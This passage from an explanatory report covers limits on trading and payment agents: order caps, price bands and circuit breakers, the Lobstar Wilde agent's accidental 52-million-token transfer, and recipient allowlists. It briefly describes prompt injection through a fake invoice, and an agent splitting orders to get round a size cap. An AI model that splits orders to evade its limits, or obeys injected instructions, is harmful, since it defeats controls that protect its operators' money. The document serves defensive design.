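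At Citigroup, training would have helped less. The trader already routinely checked the size of a trade, and the check failed because the software displayed a false number. Training could have taught traders to look at a second field, but showing an error message instead of −1 when the price was missing, or separating the two boxes more clearly, would have been more reliable. Those changes would protect any trader who used the form, so they simplify the environment.

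The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately instead of following an order through all of them. A full test with the price feed switched off might well have revealed both the −1 and the warning that gave no value.

The monitoring teams did badly. The team responsible for watching the company's own algorithmic orders was on scheduled leave. Its replacements didn't escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders, and instead telephoned other desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything. The trader who had started the episode was competent enough to end it. The trader had expected the risk system to show a positive position of about $1.1 billion, saw a rapidly growing negative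 one, and went back to look for the mistake.

Current practice combines both approaches. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. Testing was less consistent, and some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. The better firms tested new algorithms against recent periods of market stress, then made small pilot trades in the real market and examined them closely. Many firms gave an established algorithm the same review as a new one before using it in a different market.

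### Rules for AI-driven trading

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. The US market access rule already covers orders from AI models because it applies to all orders, however a customer or broker produces them. The FCA's 2025 review created no new requirements.

The most detailed recent guidance is the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published in February by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators. The briefing isn't binding, but it explains how supervisors should read the current law. If a program chooses an order's price, quantity or timing, the trade generally counts as algorithmic even when a person approves it. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve an AI agent's orders. The rules don't cover a model that only points out an opportunity, as long as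 no algorithm carries out the trade.

A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must understand, test and control it, which may be difficult when the supplier keeps the model's details secret. Firms must also retest after any material change, and ESMA gives retraining a machine-learning component as an example. ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

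Under the guidance on limits, firms should also consider the full range of signals that an AI model, including generative AI, might send to their trading software, and whether the model always gives the same output for the same input. A test of a conventional program is good evidence of what the program will do in the same situation tomorrow. Tests are weaker evidence for a model that can respond differently each time, or that the supplier has since updated, but an order limit doesn't depend on the model's consistency.

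The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems by risk, doesn't currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year. The older trading rules therefore still mainly govern this kind of trading. They require compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of a firm's algorithms, and under the guidance this means the algorithms should be explainable. A firm that trades with a large neural network will find this much harder to satisfy than a cap on order size.

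A cap would apply to an AI agent that confused shares with dollars just as it applied to Citigroup's trader. But a capable agent may respond differently when the software rejects its order as too large. If its goal is to complete the sale, an obvious next step is to split the order, as Citigroup's staff did in 2018 for a legitimate reason. A firm that gives such an agent market access needs to limit the agent's total trading as well as the size of each order.

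## Trading halts and price bands

Exchanges can restrict all traders at once, whereas a cap on orders restricts only one firm. A *trading halt* stops trading for a set time, and a *price band* forbids trades outside a range of prices. A *circuit breaker* is a halt that starts automatically when prices move by a certain amount. These rules are meant to prevent trades at absurd prices and give people time to think. But traders plan around the rules, so a halt can change what they do before it starts. It can also disrupt markets that stay open.

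### The crash of May 6, 2010

The current US rules were a response to a crash that lasted about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated it, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the summary of their joint report.

At 2:32 p.m., with the market already falling, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Each minute, the company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it tried to sell more when trading volume rose.

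This works only if high volume means that there are plenty of buyers. On May 6, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly, passing the same contracts to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. As the volume rose, the program sold faster, and it finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

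At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the company that owns the exchange, told the US Senate that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, or about 1%, in half a second. Prices stabilized when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the program kept selling until about 2:51. This one case suggests that a very short halt can stop a fall when the buyers are still around.

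Individual stocks fared worse. *Market makers* are firms that offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. Many of their programs paused automatically when prices moved too far. This was sensible for any one firm, since the price data might have been faulty and staff wanted to check. But when many firms paused together, some stocks had almost no buyers left. Only *stub quotes* remained, which are prices such as a penny or $100,000 that market makers post only because they have to quote something. Orders to sell at the best available price then traded at a penny.

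Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed, but they did not cancel sales made at 50% below the 2:40 price.

Canceling trades protected careless sellers, but it also gave buyers a reason to stay away. Suppose a market maker buys a stock at 65% below its normal price and sells a similar stock to offset the risk. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm is left with the sale and loses money if prices recover. Firms told the investigators that they had worried about this during the crash.

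### How the price bands work

In June 2010 regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% within five minutes. That pause came only after the price had already moved. *Limit up-limit down*, which replaced it from 2013, blocks trades at extreme prices in the first place. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the current calculation:

1. The *reference price* is the average price of trades over the past five minutes. It changes only if the new average is at least 1% away from the old one.
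2. For large companies and heavily traded funds priced above $3, the bands lie 5% above and below the reference price. For most other stocks above $3 they lie 10% away. Cheaper stocks have wider bands.
3. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to the lower band, or the highest bid rises to the upper band, the stock enters a *limit state*.
4. If traders don't fill or cancel the orders at the band within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

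Here is how the calculation might go for a large company's stock that has been trading at $40.

| What happens | Reference price | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock trades at around $40 | $40.00 | $38.00 | $42.00 |
| The five-minute average falls to $39.70, a change of 0.75% | $40.00 | $38.00 | $42.00 |
| The average falls to $39.40, a change of 1.5% | $39.40 | $37.43 | $41.37 |
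| A rush of selling brings the lowest offer down to $37.43, and the limit state begins | $39.40 | $37.43 | $41.37 |
| After 15 seconds, shares are still on offer at $37.43, and trading pauses | none until trading resumes | none | none |

During the last 25 minutes of the day, the band for this stock doubles to 10%. Because the bands follow the price, a stock can lose a third of its value in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough. The rule stops only sudden moves, which are more likely to be mistakes.

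In 2025 US stocks entered 97,195 limit states, but only 10,763 pauses followed the 15-second wait, or about 43 per trading day. In most of the other cases, somebody presumably bought the shares on offer or the seller withdrew them. A halt protects people after a mistake but is a false refusal after real news, and the short wait avoids many false refusals.

### August 24, 2015

The bands were tested hardest on the morning of Monday, August 24, when stocks fell sharply at the opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives a total of 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of about three halts each.

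An *exchange-traded fund* usually holds a basket of stocks, and its own shares trade on an exchange. If the fund becomes cheaper than its basket, market makers buy the fund and sell the stocks, which brings the two prices back together. To do this, they need to know what the basket is worth.

That morning they often didn't. The New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks partly by hand on volatile days, which takes longer. An SEC staff note, excerpted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that by 9:35, five minutes into the trading day, the exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. The rest could trade elsewhere, but far fewer orders than usual were waiting.

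Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of two stocks that both closed at $100. One now trades at $95 and the other hasn't opened. A market maker who thinks the second stock could open anywhere between $85 and $100 would value the fund at between $90 and $97.50. A cautious market maker bids $90 or doesn't bid. A few investors who want to sell immediately can then push the fund down to its lower price band, and the fund halts too. Anyone who was using the fund's price to value something else now lacks a current price as well.

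Trading halts can spread from funds to their options, which are rights to buy or sell at a fixed price. When a fund paused on the morning of August 24, 2015, its options paused automatically. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) reports that, even outside these pauses, options on the paused funds spent longer without firm quotes that morning than options on funds that never paused. The funds that paused were already the most troubled, so the halts may not have caused all of the difference.

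Missing stock prices can't fully explain the funds' pauses either. Three large funds track the S&P 500 and hold nearly the same stocks. Two followed the futures price fairly closely, while the third, iShares' IVV, paused twice. Between those pauses, its best buying and selling prices moved more than 250 times as far apart as usual. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) compared 926 funds. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as the quarter that lost the fewest. Heavy selling clearly mattered, though uncertainty about the stocks' prices would have been one reason for market makers to withdraw their orders.

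The late openings also interfered with another safeguard. Since 2013 the US market-wide circuit breaker has stopped all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7%. The official index used Friday's closing price for any stock that its home exchange hadn't opened yet. It therefore showed a fall of at most 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking it fell 7.8%, so the breaker never triggered. It is doubtful that another halt would have helped that morning, but the people who chose the 7% threshold surely didn't intend it to depend on how quickly one exchange opened.

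A simple 2016 amendment removed one cause of needless halts. If a stock had no opening trade, its first reference price used to be the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which can be far apart early in the day. With a bid of $20 and an offer of $42, a $40 stock got a reference price of $31, and a 10% band stopped it from trading above $34.10. The amendment replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price. Hughes reports in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses then became more than 75% less frequent.

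### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016, after a crash the previous summer. C3S, an Indian research group that studies China, noted that the plan was more cautious than the American one.

| | China, January 2016 | United States, since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | CSI 300 | S&P 500 |
| First halt | 5%, for 15 minutes | 7%, for 15 minutes |
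| Second halt | 7%, for the rest of the day | 13%, for 15 minutes |
| Third halt | none | 20%, for the rest of the day |

The breaker triggered on its first day. It halted trading at about 1:13 p.m., according to CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). Soon after trading resumed, prices reached the second threshold and the market closed. On January 7 the market closed for the day 29 minutes after opening, and trading was halted for 15 of those minutes. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

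Many critics blamed the *magnet effect*, the idea that traders who fear getting stuck rush to sell as a halt approaches, and so trigger it. CISI's *Circuit breakers* describes this incentive for a market that has fallen by 4%.

Suppose a fund manager has to raise cash today. Selling everything at once costs 1% because of the poor price, selling gradually costs 0.2%, and failing to sell before the market closes costs 3%. If a halt comes first with probability *q*, waiting costs 0.2% × (1 − *q*) + 3% × *q* on average. That is more than 1% once *q* exceeds about 29%, which is when the rush would start. Every manager who then sells at once pushes the market closer to the threshold and raises *q* for the others. But if getting stuck costs only 0.5%, as it might in a 15-minute halt, waiting is always cheaper and nobody rushes. A second threshold that closed the market for the day, only two percentage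 points below the first, was therefore particularly risky.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with a circuit breaker. Optimistic investors in the model borrow money to hold more shares. Staying in debt during a halt is unsafe because they couldn't sell if bad news arrived, so they have to sell to pessimists beforehand. Volatility rises drastically near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely, and trading activity jumps. The paper's analysis of market data supported these predictions. The breaker also generally lowers the overall price level in the model, as MIT Sloan explains, so it has a cost even on days when it doesn't trigger.

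The evidence from China is less clear. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* used intraday prices and found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. Investors also had other reasons to sell. A ban on sales by shareholders with more than 5% of a company was due to expire on January 8, and Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) mentions predictions that these shareholders might sell over 1 trillion yuan of shares. The Shanghai Composite index rose by about 2% on the first day without the breaker, but fell by more than 5% on the next trading day.

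A rush to sell plausibly explains why the market fell so quickly from the first threshold to the second, but it explains the initial 5% drop less convincingly. The breaker triggered on only two days, which is too little data to show much. The design was poor either way, because China's market was volatile enough to reach such low thresholds quite often.

### The US halts of March 2020

Before 2020, the US market-wide circuit breaker had stopped trading only once, in 1997. As the pandemic spread in 2020, it did so four times in eight trading days, always at the 7% threshold.

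| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never reached the second threshold of 13%. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended keeping the thresholds, and the SEC made the rules permanent the following year. Some of the group's members ran the system it was judging, and nobody can observe what would have happened on those mornings without a halt. On two of the four days, the market closed well below the level at which trading had halted.

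Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, questioned whether trading needed to pause so often during a major economic shock, according to MIT Sloan. If bad news has really made companies less valuable, a halt delays the fall and keeps people from selling in the meantime. March 2020 also provides little evidence about the magnet effect, because three of the halts began within about five minutes of the opening, leaving hardly any earlier trading to check for a rush to sell. BloombergQuint's *Circuit Breakers* reports that most academic studies find circuit breakers prudent but offer little evidence that they reduce panic selling, or volatility after trading resumes.

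### Bands for overnight trading

The price bands did not change substantively in 2025. In 2023, the exchanges proposed amending the LULD Plan to move nearly all exchange-traded products into the group with the tighter 5% bands, but the SEC rejected the amendment in an order published in the Federal Register (2024).

Longer trading hours then required a bigger decision. Several US exchanges scheduled trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. to begin on December 6, 2026, mostly to serve investors overseas. Overnight trades on existing private venues made up 0.8% of US volume in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). With so few trades, a five-minute average may be based on one unusual price, or there may be no trades to average.

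The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore approved bands that stay fixed all night. They depend on two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $40 and rises to $44 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade overnight between $32 and $52.80.

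For stocks that closed at $1 or more, each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price. A stock that closes at $5 and stays there can therefore trade anywhere from $2 to $8. This prevents trades at a penny, but a careless buyer could still overpay by 60%.

Trading doesn't pause automatically when a stock's price reaches an overnight band. The stock's main exchange can declare a halt, for example when the bands are keeping the price from adjusting to news, and that halt lasts until the end of the night session. Leaving out the automatic pause seems sensible, since few additional buyers are likely to turn up within five minutes at 3 a.m. In a poll by the exchange operator MEMX, 74% of members wanted price bands during all open hours, but MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) calls it unclear whether halts would add anything to fixed bands. The exchanges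 plan to replace these interim rules once they have data on overnight trading.

### What better traders could have fixed

Some of the losses came from plain mistakes. In 2010 the mutual fund company could have used a program that slowed its selling when prices fell, as it had done before. Investors who sold at a penny could have set a minimum price. In 2015 skilled traders could partly make up for missing information. While IVV's price was swinging wildly, the gap between buying and selling prices for IVV options, when they weren't halted, was about as wide as for options on the other two funds. Traders were probably using the prices of the futures and the other funds to value IVV options.

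A trader's competence helps less when the best choice depends on what other traders do. A market maker deciding whether to stay in a collapsing market needs to know whether its competitors will stay and whether the exchange will later cancel its trades. Being better at judging a stock's value doesn't help it predict either. Regulators addressed the second uncertainty within months of the 2010 crash by introducing clearer rules on cancellation.

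Greater skill could make the rush to sell before a halt worse, because traders who were better at predicting the halt would presumably start selling sooner. The investors in Chen and colleagues' model are already rational, and each sells early because it is the right choice individually. Exchanges can weaken the incentive to sell early by keeping halts short and placing the next threshold far away, so that traders lose less by waiting.

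## Currencies and units: the Lobstar Wilde transfer

Besides limiting orders and halting trading, a designer can change the unit an agent works in so that it has fewer conversions to get wrong. Citigroup's trader confused dollars with units of an index. An AI agent that pays in cryptocurrency often has to convert dollars into tokens at a changing price, then tokens into the much smaller units that the ledger records.

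### A gift of 52 million tokens

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde an account on X and a digital wallet containing $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana *blockchain* (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). The agent's task was to turn the money into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Strangers soon created LOBSTAR, a *memecoin* (a token whose price depends mostly on online attention), and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

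When people begged from the agent on X, it routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent them the tokens and posted a mocking reply. On February 22 a user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL (about $310) for treatment. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR but then sent him its entire holding, and nobody could reverse the transfer. *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026) gives the amount as 52,439,283 tokens. According to ForkLog, the agent then posted that it had tried to send "four dollars", although 4 SOL was worth almost 80 times as much.

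Estimates of the tokens' value differ widely. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts it at roughly $250,000 at the time, while SolanaFloor gives $441,000 and Pash about $450,000. The price was moving quickly, and ForkLog reports values of $250,000 at the transfer and $440,000 later, after the incident had attracted buyers. The agent's own post also mentioned a quarter of a million dollars, so the lower figure is probably more accurate for the time of the transfer.

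All these figures are the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which applies only to small trades. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and reportedly received only around $40,000, because there were too few buyers.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Many tokens trade against a *pool*, a software-managed stock of the token and another currency. In the most basic design, the software sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose a pool holds 10 million LOBSTAR and $47,600. The price is then $0.00476 per token, which values 52.4 million tokens at about $250,000. If somebody sells them all to the pool, it will hold 62.4 million tokens and $47,600 × 10 / 62.4, or about $7,600. The seller receives the difference, about $40,000. The real sale may have involved several trades and pools, but a market about this thin would explain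 the reported figures.

Pash's agent would presumably have had the same trouble selling. By that measure, the mistake cost about $40,000, less than a tenth of the loss most headlines reported.

### From dollars to the smallest unit

Dividing the intended value of a payment by the token's market price gives the number of tokens to send. Blockchains usually store amounts as whole numbers of a token's smallest unit, so software multiplies the number of tokens by 10 to the power of *d*, where *d* is the token's number of *decimals*. USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, has six decimals, so one USDC is 1,000,000 units.

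Such a token is called a *stablecoin*. The following example compares a $310 payment in USDC with one in an invented volatile token.

| Step | Volatile token | USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Intended value | $310 | $310 |
| Price per token | $0.005 | $1 |
| Number of tokens | 62,000 | 310 |
| Decimals | 6 | 6 |
| Smallest units | 62,000,000,000 | 310,000,000 |

If the agent uses an old price of $0.004 for the volatile token, it sends 77,500 tokens, which are now worth $387.50. With USDC it can normally skip the price step, so it can't make this mistake.

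The decimal step is the same for both. SOL has nine decimals, and an agent that wrongly applies nine to USDC will try to send 310,000 USDC instead of 310. If it leaves out the decimal step, it will send 310 of the smallest units, worth about a thirtieth of a cent. The wallet's balance limits the damage when the amount is too large. A wallet with 50,000 USDC can't send 310,000, so that transfer fails.

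Even if an agent uses only one stablecoin, the number of decimals can vary by blockchain. Tether's USDT has six on Ethereum, but the version on BNB Chain has 18. A safer design is a payment tool that accepts an amount in dollars, looks up the token's decimals and does the arithmetic in ordinary software, so the model doesn't have to handle decimals for any token. For a volatile token, the tool also needs a reliable source of prices.

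### A unit error or a lost record

Soon after the transfer, an X user called Branch suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and had misread a raw number from the software it was using. Sikder reports the smaller number as the intended amount. Confusing whole tokens with smallest units would normally cause a larger error, such as a factor of a million for a token with six decimals. A factor of 1,000 could come from applying SOL's nine decimals to a six-decimal token, or from confusing a decimal point with a thousands separator.

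Pash published a different explanation under the name pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He attributes the transfer to a chain of events that began with a software crash:

1. The agent issued a tool call whose name was longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. The provider then rejected the whole conversation each time the agent tried to continue it.
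2. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, normally prompts the model to save important facts to files before it shortens a long conversation. The crash bypassed this step.
3. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its earlier conversations. It recovered its routine of buying and giving away tokens, but not the fact that it already held about 52 million of them.
4. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance. It took the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it.

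The amount sent favors Pash's explanation. According to COIN360, blockchain records show that the agent sent its full balance in one transfer, as it would have if it mistook its balance for its purchase. If it had meant to send 52,439 tokens and multiplied by 1,000, the result would have matched its exact balance only by an extraordinary coincidence.

Pash's explanation also accounts for the factor of about 1,000, since a holding worth between $250,000 and $441,000 is roughly 800 to 1,500 times the size of a $300 purchase. The figure of 52,439 is the amount sent without its last three digits, so somebody may have derived it from that amount.

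A mixture of the two explanations is still possible. The agent could have misread its balance as 52,439 tokens, found that this was worth about the right amount, and sent everything. The blockchain can't rule this out, because it records the transfer but not what the model had read beforehand. Pash had access to the agent's logs, which makes his account the best available, but he had a stake in the story. Trading in LOBSTAR earned fees for the agent's wallet, which held over $300,000 by the end of the day, and some traders wondered whether the episode was a publicity stunt.

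### What would have stopped the transfer

| Remedy | If the agent made a unit error | If it took its holding for the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Paying in a dollar stablecoin | Error still possible but easier to notice | Probably prevented |
| Limit of $500 per transfer | Prevented | Prevented |
| Check that the wallet holds enough | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Comparing balances before and after the purchase | Not reliably prevented | Prevented |
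| More careful model | Probably prevented | Probably prevented |

If the agent had held stablecoins, it wouldn't have had to buy anything before paying, so it couldn't have confused a purchase with its existing holding. The amount would also have been easier to judge, because 250,000 USDC is obviously too much for a $310 gift, while the value of 52 million memecoins isn't clear from the number. Even with no stablecoins, the agent could have sent 4 SOL without using a price, since the man had asked for SOL and the wallet contained some.

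But either currency would have changed what the agent was doing. Its purchases of LOBSTAR generated fees and publicity, which were part of the reason for the gifts. An agent whose job is to trade volatile tokens could not do most of that job if it were allowed to hold only dollars.

A limit on each transfer would have interfered less with the agent's usual payments. Pash describes gifts of a few hundred dollars and rewards of $500, so a $500 limit would have blocked few, if any, of them. The limit should be in dollars, because a cap on the number of tokens, like a cap on shares, allows larger payments as the price rises. The price used for the limit need not be very accurate. Even if it were ten times too low, the software would have valued the 52 million tokens at $25,000 or more and refused the transfer. As with orders on an exchange, the agent would also need a limit on its total payments.

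The agent checked its balance, but it had no earlier figure to subtract, so the check alone could not replace the information it had lost. If the wallet had held 52,379,283 tokens before the purchase and 52,439,283 afterward, the difference of 60,000 would have been the amount to send. It would be better still for the trading software to report how many tokens the agent had just bought, so that the agent could use that number directly.

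A more careful model could have noticed the problem without any of these changes. At 52 million tokens for $300, each token would cost about $0.0000057, but the market price was more than 800 times as high. Current models can easily do this arithmetic, but it is hard to get an agent to do it every time, including in the middle of a routine that has worked before.

### How often models get amounts wrong

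In *INTENT2TX*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can turn an ordinary request into a correct Ethereum transaction. They collected 29,921 single transactions and 1,575 transaction sequences that people made between March 2025 and January 2026, and used another language model to write a plausible request for each one. The tested model had to name the right contract (a program on the blockchain), the function to call, and every amount and address in the correct format.

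In one example, the user wants to send 4.399312393802940721 LPT. The token has 18 decimals, so the model has to write the amount as 4399312393802940721. The researchers gave the models a list of common contract addresses, but it didn't include the tokens' decimals.

Without examples, GPT 5.2 did best on single transactions, exactly matching the reference in 6% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.5 matched it in 1%. When the researchers added the three most similar solved examples to each request, these figures rose to 39% and 41%. This measure is strict, because a transaction can differ from the reference and still do what the user wanted. Pan and colleagues therefore also ran the answers on a copy of the blockchain and checked whether the balance changes were within 1% of the correct amounts.

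| Model | Right result without examples | Right result with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 54.1% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 49.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did slightly better with examples than Claude Opus 4.5 did without them. For this task, relevant information made up for a very large difference in general ability. All the models are at least one generation old, and newer ones would probably score higher.

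Many of the failures didn't involve amounts, since a model could also choose the wrong contract or function. Pan and colleagues describe individual amount errors but don't count them. Llama 3.1 8B put a decimal number into a field that accepts only whole numbers. This error is fairly safe, because the software can't encode the transaction. Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to send 15,107,747.49 tokens and left off the 0.49, a tiny loss. An error in the number of zeros would be much more dangerous, because the result would still be a valid amount.

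The benchmark itself seems to contain such an error. One request is for at least 153.71 million tokens, but the reference answer corresponds to about 1,537 million if the token has the usual 18 decimals. The model that wrote the request from the original transaction probably made the amount ten times too small.

Using a stablecoin clearly removes the price step, but the number of errors this would prevent is still a guess. The benchmark can't show it, because the researchers didn't repeat the same payments in different currencies. A direct test would keep the agent, the recipients and the dollar amounts the same, and change only the currency.

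### Agents that rely on outdated conclusions

Lobstar Wilde had no record of its holding. An agent can also have an outdated record. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) reports this problem in a cryptocurrency wallet that Yin's company runs with AI agents. In one type of failure, an agent correctly concluded that a user had no account at the exchange Hyperliquid. After the user had fixed this, the agent kept repeating its conclusion without checking again.

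Yin's remedy requires the agent to look up the current state before it repeats a payment or trade, regardless of what is in the conversation. The wallet also checks the balance on the blockchain just before it signs a transaction, because faster services that keep copies of balances can be out of date. That check blocks a payment only if the balance is too low, so it would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer.

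A different safeguard in the same wallet might have caught the error. Before a payment, the software shows the user the source, destination, and amount, with the amount in both smallest units and ordinary form, and waits for approval. A person would probably have rejected a transfer of 52 million tokens. But when an agent works unattended, as Lobstar Wilde did, the wallet checks only whether the agent may make that type of payment. In Yin's example, the wallet allows an agent to send ten units when it should send one. Yin proposes adding limits on amounts and destinations.

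Yin tested the wallet's safeguards on 60 difficult requests designed to provoke the failures seen in use. With Claude as the underlying model, the agent responded acceptably to 81.7% of them, compared with 10.2% for a version without the main safeguards. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the gap was much smaller, 60.0% compared with 56.7%, mainly because that model already declined most of the risky requests. The comparison is rough because the test of the unprotected version recorded only whether the model asked to make a payment and didn't let it continue. Still, it suggests that the same safeguards can help much more with one model than with another. Switching off the balance check alone made no measurable difference with Claude, partly because the agent looked up balances with another tool anyway.

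In the wallet's most expensive reported error, an agent tried to exchange 200 USDT, a stablecoin, for bitcoin, received a message that the exchange had failed, and tried again. Both attempts had succeeded, so it spent 400 USDT. The currency was stable and the amount was right each time, but the agent had wrong information about the first payment.

### When a stablecoin isn't worth a dollar

The practical case for stablecoins is that the number of tokens is also the value in dollars. A limit of 500 tokens means $500 without any price data, and a person reading the agent's log can see at once that a payment is too large. Much of the public argument for giving stablecoins to AI agents comes from companies that issue them or process payments in them, and that profit if agents use them. The argument about units is still sound, as long as the token is worth a dollar.

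USDC is meant to be worth one dollar, but it traded for less for a few days in March 2023. Circle, its issuer, had $3.3 billion of USDC's reserves at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed, and the price fell below 90 cents. It recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. At a price of 88 cents, an agent that owed $310 and sent 310 USDC would have paid only $272.80. The agent could have avoided this by checking the price, but that adds back a step that the system's designers may have removed the means to do.

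TerraUSD never recovered. It had no comparable reserve of dollars and relied mainly on a promise that holders could swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, another token. In May 2022, so many people sold TerraUSD that the system created huge amounts of LUNA, whose price collapsed, and the promise became worthless. A payment agent that treated every token with "USD" in its name as a dollar would have kept accepting TerraUSD.

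The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, objects to stablecoins more generally. Its *Anchoring trust in money* (2026) notes that stablecoins' market prices deviate from a dollar, mostly by moderate amounts, and that holders often face obstacles in redeeming them. It compares current stablecoins to shares in an exchange-traded fund. Stablecoins compete with the money central banks oversee, so central banks have their own interest in this debate, but an agent's designer still has to plan for these problems.

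Small deviations from a stablecoin's peg matter little to an agent that holds the coins for a few minutes to make a payment, but they matter more to one that keeps a company's cash in them. An agent that pays bills in euros will also usually still need an exchange rate, since BIS reports that 99.4% of stablecoins backed by ordinary currency, by value, follow the US dollar.

Stablecoins also bring back some confusion about what the agent holds. A coin on Ethereum isn't interchangeable with a coin of the same name on Solana, because the two ledgers don't communicate directly. An agent has to choose the right blockchain as well as the right amount, and public blockchains have no central authority that can reverse a mistake. An issuer can sometimes freeze the tokens at a particular address, but a payment agent can't count on a freeze before the recipient spends them, which took Lobstar Wilde's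 recipient only about fifteen minutes.

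## Approved-recipient lists for agents that make payments

An agent can get the amount and currency of a payment right and still send it to the wrong recipient, for example because it mixed up two account numbers or a thief tricked it. An *allowlist* prevents many such payments by blocking every payment to a recipient that isn't on an approved list.

The agent must not be able to bypass the list. A blockchain payment needs a signature from the wallet's private key, so an agent that holds the key can pay anyone. The designer can instead give the key to a *guard*, an ordinary program that signs a proposed payment only if the recipient is on the list. If the agent also uses smart contracts, the guard has to check which contract and function the agent is calling, and whether the call would let somebody withdraw money later. For card payments, the designer can give the agent a substitute card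 number, and the card network or bank declines any charge outside that number's limits.

A cardholder can usually dispute a mistaken charge, whereas blockchain payments are irreversible, as Algithami (2026) notes in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*.

### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in material that an AI agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page or e-mail as one body of text. An attacker might, for example, send an invoice stating that a supplier has changed its bank account.

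AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a system that Google announced in September 2025 for purchases by AI agents. Its designers assume that preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible, so they treat every language model involved in a purchase as a potential attacker. The limits therefore have to hold even when the agent is doing what a thief wants.

An allowlist restricts where the agent can send money, but it doesn't make the agent harder to mislead. An attacker can still get the agent to pay an approved recipient too much, too often or for the wrong thing. Payment systems therefore also limit the amount and purpose of payments.

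### Limits in current payment systems

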